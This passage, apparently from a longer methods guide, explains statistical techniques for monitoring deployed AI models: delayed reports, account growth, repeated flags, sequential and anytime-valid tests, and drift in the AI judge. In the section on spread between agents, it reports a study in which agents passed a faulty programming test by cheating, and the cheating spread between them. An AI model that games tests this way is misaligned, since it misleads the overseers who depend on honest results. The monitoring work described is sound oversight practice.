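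With this method, Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. Their full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove these changes, with good ads making them more willing to click and poor ads less willing.

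Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business. They also checked that the method found no learning where there should be none, and that larger changes had larger effects. Google identified users by browser cookies, which people can delete, so the results might apply only to unusually long-lasting cookies. The researchers consider this unlikely because it would not explain why ad quality predicts the results.

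A developer could copy the final stage when it retires a model. If it has kept randomly assigned groups of users on the old and new versions for three months, it can move both groups to the same version and compare their flag rates. A difference would show that using one version had led to riskier habits.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper method, because staggered starts require many groups and changes to the testing system. It needs only one group on the new version and one on the old:

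learning = change in the new-version group − change in the old-version group

In the invented example, this is (9 − 6) − (11 − 10) = 2 flags between January and March, the same as before. In a simulated 14-day test, the cheaper method estimated the size of the effect with less than half the standard error, because each group was larger.

Sadeghi and colleagues' method assumes that the new version's immediate effect stays the same throughout the test. They say seasonal changes large enough to cause serious bias are rare, but Google's researchers found that even small changes could overwhelm the learning effect. AI developers have more reason to follow Google's approach, because they often update system prompts and safeguards after a release. If an update in February made the new model worse for everyone, Sadeghi and colleagues' method would count the decline as learning. A March comparison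 of groups with different start dates would avoid this error, because all the groups would have the updated model.

Both methods require people to stay in their assigned groups. Someone with two accounts may use both versions, and a jailbreak discovered in one group can spread to the others. If the new version drives some users away, the groups may no longer be comparable, so the developer should also count the users who leave. Holdouts also pose a safety risk, because a developer may have to keep some people on a model with known weaknesses.

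These experiments randomize when people start using a model, but not when they sign up. A developer with a waiting list could also randomize sign-up dates by admitting people in random order. People admitted early and late would then be similar, so γ would be zero unless the product they first encountered had a lasting effect on them. If γ is zero, the difference between older and newer accounts on one date, α − γ, equals α. Subtracting α from the trend within a cohort, α + π, would then give π, the effect of calendar date.

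## Which estimators to use for deployment monitoring

Few developers can run long randomized comparisons, so most monitoring depends on choosing an estimator that suits the question and the available records.

| Question | Time scale | Main artifact | Estimator | Key assumption | Report no clear trend if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are public incidents becoming more frequent? | Date of the incident | Late reports, unknown exposure | Nowcast counts in a negative binomial regression with an exposure offset | Reporting delays and the share reported are stable | Exposure is unknown, or the trend depends on corrections to the latest months |
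| How many accounts ever misuse a model? | Account age | Unequal follow-up, departures | Kaplan-Meier, weighted if necessary, for net risk; Aalen-Johansen for expected cases; both with delayed entry | The log contains whatever links departure to risk | The interval for the difference between cohorts includes zero |
| How often do accounts misuse it? | Account age | A few very active users | Mean cumulative function with robust variance | Users act independently | One user or team accounts for the change |
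| Does a new version behave worse? | Calendar date, the same for both versions | Different users and tasks | Ratio of rates between randomized groups, or standardized rates without randomization | Both versions face the same users, tasks and classifier | The interval for the ratio includes 1 |
| When do conversations go wrong? | Turn number | Users who stop early | Discrete-time hazard regression | Stopping is unrelated to failure | The change appears only at turns that few conversations reach |
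| Are very rare, severe events becoming more common? | Exposure since release | Counts of zero or one | Exact Poisson limits, or the rule of three | The developer would have detected an event | The old rate predicts fewer than three events |

A developer that reports "no clear trend" should also give the smallest change its data could have detected, because the model's behavior may have changed undetected.

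### Repeated misuse

A Kaplan-Meier curve uses only each account's first event. If accounts stay open after a flag, the **mean cumulative function** uses every flag. It estimates the average number of flags per account by age t:

MCF(t) = Σ dᵢ / nᵢ, added over all event times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of flags at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of accounts under observation at that age, including those with earlier flags.

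Suppose a developer monitors four accounts. A gets flags at 1, 2 and 5 months, C gets one at 2 months, and B and D get none. B leaves at 3 months, and the others stay for six. The mean cumulative function rises to 1/4 = 0.25 at month 1, to 0.25 + 2/4 = 0.75 at month 2, and, with three accounts left, to 0.75 + 1/3 = 1.08 at month 5. Dividing four flags by four accounts would give 1.00, which assumes B would have had no flags in the three months after it left.

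Like the Kaplan-Meier estimate of net risk, this estimate describes what would happen if no accounts left, and it relies on the same assumption about departures. To predict how many flags will actually arrive, an analyst multiplies each dᵢ/nᵢ by the share of accounts that have not yet left.

### Regression for counts

Regression can compare rates while allowing for growth and other changes. A typical model is:

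log(expected flags) = log(account-months) + a + b · month + c · (new version)

The first term on the right is the exposure offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the account-months doubles the expected number of flags. The new version's flag rate is eᶜ times the old version's.

Poisson regression assumes that the variance of a count equals its mean, μ. Real counts usually vary more, because a news story or a shared jailbreak affects many users at once. **Negative binomial regression** allows for this with a variance of μ + κμ², where κ is estimated from the data. If a product averages 100 flags a month, the Poisson standard deviation is 10. If the actual standard deviation is 30, κ is 0.08. A month with 125 flags is then ordinary, although a Poisson model would treat it as a 2.5-sigma event.

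For failures by conversation turn, the analyst makes one row for each turn that a conversation reaches and marks whether it failed there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* fits a logistic regression to such rows:

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + β · (test condition)

Each step t has its own baseline αₜ, so the model can compare conditions without assuming that risk stays constant through a conversation.

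### Many events from one source

Several flags from one user are not independent evidence. Suppose a month has 100 flags, with one each from 60 users and 40 from another user. The Poisson standard error is √100 = 10. A **robust variance** adds up each user's flags before squaring them, which gives a standard error of about √(60 × 1² + 40²) = 41. An apparent increase of 30 flags would be three Poisson standard errors but less than one robust standard error.

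Grouping by user is not enough if behavior spreads between AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which the agents could pass only by breaking the rules. In networks of 256 agents, each saw the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

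A developer who saw only that rising curve could wrongly conclude that the models had got worse, even though their weights never changed. The agents did not show behavioral drift as defined here, because their inputs changed when a neighbor's cheat became visible.

Spread between agents also reduces the effective sample size. If the outcomes of any two agents in a network have a correlation of 0.1, 256 agents provide about as much information as 256 / (1 + 255 × 0.1) = 9.7 independent ones. The analyst should group events by whatever the agents share, such as a team, a codebase or a message board. The robust variance is reliable only when there are many such groups.

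Not every behavior spreads this way. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, seeing what their peers were doing had almost no effect on how often agents gave up waiting for the larger reward. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unknown how much cheating spreads among deployed agents.

### When nothing has happened

A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the rate. If each of n independent trials has probability p of an event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The upper 95% confidence limit on p after n trials without an event is therefore about 3/n, which is called the **rule of three**. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) notes that drug regulators use this rule for side effects that did not appear in clinical trials.

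Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. By the rule of three, its true cheating rate in that setting could still be as high as 3.6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI. Three million conversations without a confirmed severe event rule out rates above one per million only if the developer would have caught every event. If it would have caught only 60% of them, the limit rises to 1.7 per million.

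The same arithmetic shows when a comparison is premature. If the old model caused one severe event per million conversations, a new model with the same rate has a 37% chance of causing none in its first million conversations and a 5% chance of causing none in its first three million.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

An ordinary p-value limits false alarms for one test run at a time chosen in advance. If nothing changes, a developer who tests each week's count separately at the 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

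Repeated tests on overlapping data can still produce many false alarms, even though the tests are not independent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied systems in which one language model scores another's answers. A standard test on a rolling window, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams for one data set and 67% for another.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor by its alarm time, the first moment when a chosen statistic exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

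### Sequential tests from vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers face the same choice, since they want to stop a harmful vaccine quickly without raising alarms over chance. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 18 recent studies that monitored vaccines almost as data arrived, most of them weekly or monthly. Most of the studies used versions of the **maximized sequential probability ratio test** (maxSPRT), the successor to a test from 1945. Under the 1945 test, researchers had to specify in advance how large an increase they were looking for, and a wrong guess could delay or hide a signal.

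At each look, maxSPRT compares the total number of events so far, O, with the number expected at the baseline rate, E. For Poisson counts, the statistic is:

LLR = O · ln(O/E) − (O − E) if O is greater than E, and 0 otherwise

The log-likelihood ratio is the log of how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting increase than under no increase. If the baseline predicts 15 events and 24 occur, it is 24 × ln(1.6) − 9 = 2.28.

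Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain how to set the threshold by simulation:

1. Generate a large number of histories, such as a million, in which the rate never changes.
2. Calculate the LLR at every planned look and keep each history's highest value.
3. Choose the threshold that only 5% of these highest values exceed.

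The threshold therefore depends on the number of looks and the expected counts, which the analyst must specify before starting.

This controls false alarms from chance but not from bias. To measure both, Schuemie and colleagues tested a 2009 flu vaccine against 93 outcomes it should not cause, such as a bruised toe. One method compared vaccinated people with the previous year's rates. The other compared the same people's rates soon after vaccination and at other times. The target false-alarm rate was 5%:

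| Correction | Previous year's rates | Same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| maxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration for bias | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Calibration uses the spread of results for harmless outcomes to estimate how far bias can move a result. It helped more than maxSPRT in the first column, and the second comparison hardly needed either correction. This suggests that a fair comparison group matters more for a developer than a sophisticated test.

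A developer could calibrate with outcomes that a model update can't affect, such as declined cards or forgotten passwords. If these also seem to rise after a release, something besides the model has changed. But the method usually requires 50 to 100 such outcomes, and a developer may not have enough that resemble misuse.

Changes in recording can reverse a result. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early American test of these methods that found fewer seizures after an older whooping cough vaccine than after its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. The researchers found strong trends in recorded seizures, most likely because hospitals and clinics were collecting more data.

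Errors in the records that are corrected only later can also raise the false-alarm rate. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, simulated a test in which some events counted against a vaccine really belonged to the comparison group. With three such errors, the false-alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 18.2%. Planning for up to three errors brought it down to 4.1% but delayed the alarm. When the risk had doubled and the data contained no errors, the test needed an average of 78 events instead of 53. A developer faces the same tradeoff if it sometimes credits a flag to the wrong model version.

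### Tests that allow a look at any time

Anytime-valid tests don't require analysts to decide in advance when to check the data or when to stop monitoring. Such a test works like a series of bets, starting with $1, against the claim that the rate is unchanged. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. An analyst can therefore check after every event and reject the claim as soon as the total reaches $20, while keeping the false-alarm rate within that limit.

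Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a formula for event counts. In its simplest form, the gambler's money after n events, when the baseline predicts L, is:

M = n! · eᴸ / (1 + L)ⁿ⁺¹

With 24 events against an expected 15, an ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.02, which many dashboards would mark as significant, but M is 1.6, far below 20.

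The values of L for which M stays at or below 20 form an anytime-valid confidence interval. For 24 events it runs from 11.6 to 42.6, while an ordinary 95% interval runs from 15.4 to 35.7. It is wider because it has to remain valid whenever the developer looks at the data. With zero events, M reaches 20 when L is 4.74, so a developer who checks continuously should replace the rule of three's 3/n with 4.7/n.

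When two versions run at the same time, the analyst doesn't need a baseline. If each handles half of the traffic and they are equally safe, each new flag is equally likely to come from either version, however much total traffic varies during the day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies this idea to software releases. In one example, its test took less than a second to detect a fall in successful video starts on a new version.

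### When the judge changes

These tests detect a change in flags, which could come from the model or the classifier. *Who Drifted* separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The current judge regularly re-scores answers from this set. The monitored product can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

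With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five new items, Li's system detected a real change of judge model in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after around 500 items. It never attributed the change to the product. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first data set. A small anchor set can therefore make the classifier seem stable when it is not.

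### A proposal for medical AI

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests. It cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

Their proposal has two stages. The first looks for changes in the data, such as older patients (covariate shift) or a new relationship between symptoms and disease (concept drift). The second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

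- **Null hypothesis:** performance before − performance now ≤ τ
- **Alternative:** performance before − performance now > τ

Suitable tests for each purpose include t-tests for averages, Levene's test for variability, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov and maximum mean discrepancy tests for whole distributions. If performance has fallen, a hospital then looks for the patients most affected.

Setting τ in advance is good practice for any developer, because with enough data even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. But the proposal covers only predictive models and explicitly excludes language models. Its tests assume independent samples, and repeated use by the same people doesn't produce them. They also compare two samples only once, so a hospital that ran them every week would need sequential versions.

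Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that correct diagnoses are often late or expensive to obtain and that most tests detect slow decline poorly. Combining a few human labels with many from another AI model might help when labels are scarce. In tests on a question-answering model, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that this significantly shortened the time to an alarm.

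### A simulated example

This simulated data set combines late reports, growth and departures. It uses average counts, without random variation, so the effect of each correction is easy to see.

- A product opens on 1 January with 100,000 accounts.
- In the middle of each month from February to June, it gains 10,000, 30,000, 60,000, 120,000 and 240,000 new accounts.
- At the end of every month, 10% of open accounts leave for reasons unrelated to their risk. This includes the few that the developer closes for misuse.
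- The true hazard of a first misuse is always 100 per 100,000 account-months.
- Reviewers confirm 60% of cases in the month they happen, 80% by the end of the next month, 90% by the end of the month after that, and the rest a month later.

On 30 June, the dashboard divides each month's confirmed cases by the number of accounts registered by the end of that month. The last four columns show cases per 100,000, with each correction added to the previous ones:

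| Month | Accounts registered | Confirmed cases | Raw rate | Late reports corrected | Growth also corrected | Departures also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| February | 110,000 | 95 | 86 | 86 | 90 | 100 |
| March | 140,000 | 105 | 75 | 75 | 84 | 100 |
| April | 200,000 | 124 | 62 | 69 | 81 | 100 |
| May | 320,000 | 169 | 53 | 66 | 81 | 100 |
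| June | 560,000 | 218 | 39 | 65 | 83 | 100 |

The raw rate falls by 61% in five months, although misuse is no less common. For June, the corrections work as follows:

1. **Late reports.** Only 60% of June's cases have been confirmed, so the analyst divides the count by 0.6. This gives 364 cases (before rounding) and a rate of 65.
2. **Growth.** The 240,000 accounts that opened in mid-June were at risk for only half the month. Counting each as half an account-month reduces the denominator to 440,000 and raises the rate to 83.
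3. **Departures.** About 76,000 of those account-months belong to accounts that had already left. Removing them leaves 364,000, and the rate is 100.

The corrected figure is less precise. June's raw rate has a 95% interval of about 34 to 44, which is far from the true rate. The corrected interval is about 85 to 115, allowing for chance variation in both the number of cases and the estimated share confirmed. With the corrected interval, an analyst could rule out the apparent fall of 61%, but not a real fall of 10%.

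If reviewers had sped up and confirmed 70% of June's cases, dividing by 0.6 would give a rate of 117, a false increase of 17%.

### How long a real increase takes to detect

Now suppose a new model replaces the old one on 1 July and raises the hazard by 20%. Growth also stops, so the number of open accounts stays at 450,000, with 620,000 registered by the end of July. The increase would not appear on the original dashboard, which would show a rate of 52 for both June and July because June has gained more late reports.

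The developer starts an anytime-valid test on 1 July, using the formula for M and a baseline of 15 cases a day. Reviewers confirm half of all cases immediately, another 40% at a steady rate over the next 60 days, and the remaining 10% on day 90. If cases are spread evenly through a month, this schedule gives the same monthly percentages as before.

The table shows the day on which M reaches 20 if cases arrive at their average rate:

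| True increase | If reviewers confirmed every case at once | Baseline adjusted for late reports | Each day's cases left out for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93 | 114 | 156 |
| 20% | 22 | 35 | 84 |
| 50% | 4 | 7 | 64 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 61 |

In practice, chance could move the alarm for a 20% increase by two weeks or more in either direction.

The last column follows the common practice in vaccine monitoring of waiting until the data are at least 90% complete. Gandhi and colleagues report waits of 12 weeks, though during the COVID-19 pandemic some researchers adjusted for late data instead. Waiting is safer when reporting speeds are uncertain, but here it delays the alarm from day 2 to day 61 when misuse doubles.

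The faster method relies more heavily on the delay model. Under that model, reviewers should have confirmed 62% of the cases since the release by day 35. If they worked faster and confirmed 74%, the count would be the same as if misuse had risen 20%.

An error in the baseline can also cause an alarm. Lindon and Kallus prove that their test eventually detects any lasting difference from the baseline, however small. If the developer had set the baseline 5% too low, the test would typically raise a false alarm after about 13 months.

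Keeping a random half of accounts on the old model would avoid both problems, because changes in reviewers' speed would affect both halves equally and the old model would supply the baseline. But a comparable coin-toss test would take about 116 days instead of 35 to detect the 20% increase, because only half the accounts would use the new model and the comparison group's count would also vary by chance.

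Developers can use both kinds of test. A fast alarm based on adjusted counts can prompt them to investigate or temporarily restrict a model, but they should wait for the comparison that depends on fewer assumptions before claiming publicly that a model is safer or more dangerous. When the potential harm is severe, a false alarm may do much less harm than a month's delay, so a lower alarm threshold makes sense. Developers should set the threshold before the data arrive.

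### What to log

These corrections are possible only if the developer records the right fields from the start:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Account opening date and date observation began | Correct account ages and delayed entry |
| Date observation ended | Account-months and the risk set |
| Reason for exit | Separating bans, voluntary departures and the end of logging |
| Event date | Placing an event in the month it happened |
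| Detection date, and the date of each later correction | Estimating delays and reconstructing what the data showed on any past date |
| Model version, including system prompt and safeguards | Comparing versions and finding the date of a change |
| Classifier version, including threshold and review rules | Separating a change in detection from a change in behavior |
| User, task and agent team | Standardization and robust variance |

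If a reviewer reverses a verdict in August, the log should still show that the case counted as confirmed in July.

### What to publish with a trend

Raw and corrected series belong side by side, so that readers can see how much of the trend comes from the corrections. A published trend should also include:

- the number of events and the amount of exposure for each period, with the date of the data
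- the definition of an event, and the dates when the model, classifier or reporting rules changed
- the number of accounts that left, by reason
- a confidence interval that allows for repeated events from one user or team
- how often the developer checked the data, and whether it chose the test and stopping rule in advance
- the assumption that matters most, and how wrong it would have to be to reverse the conclusion

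For the simulated June figure, the last item could read: "This estimate assumes that reviewers have confirmed 60% of June's cases. If they have confirmed more than that, misuse has fallen since January."
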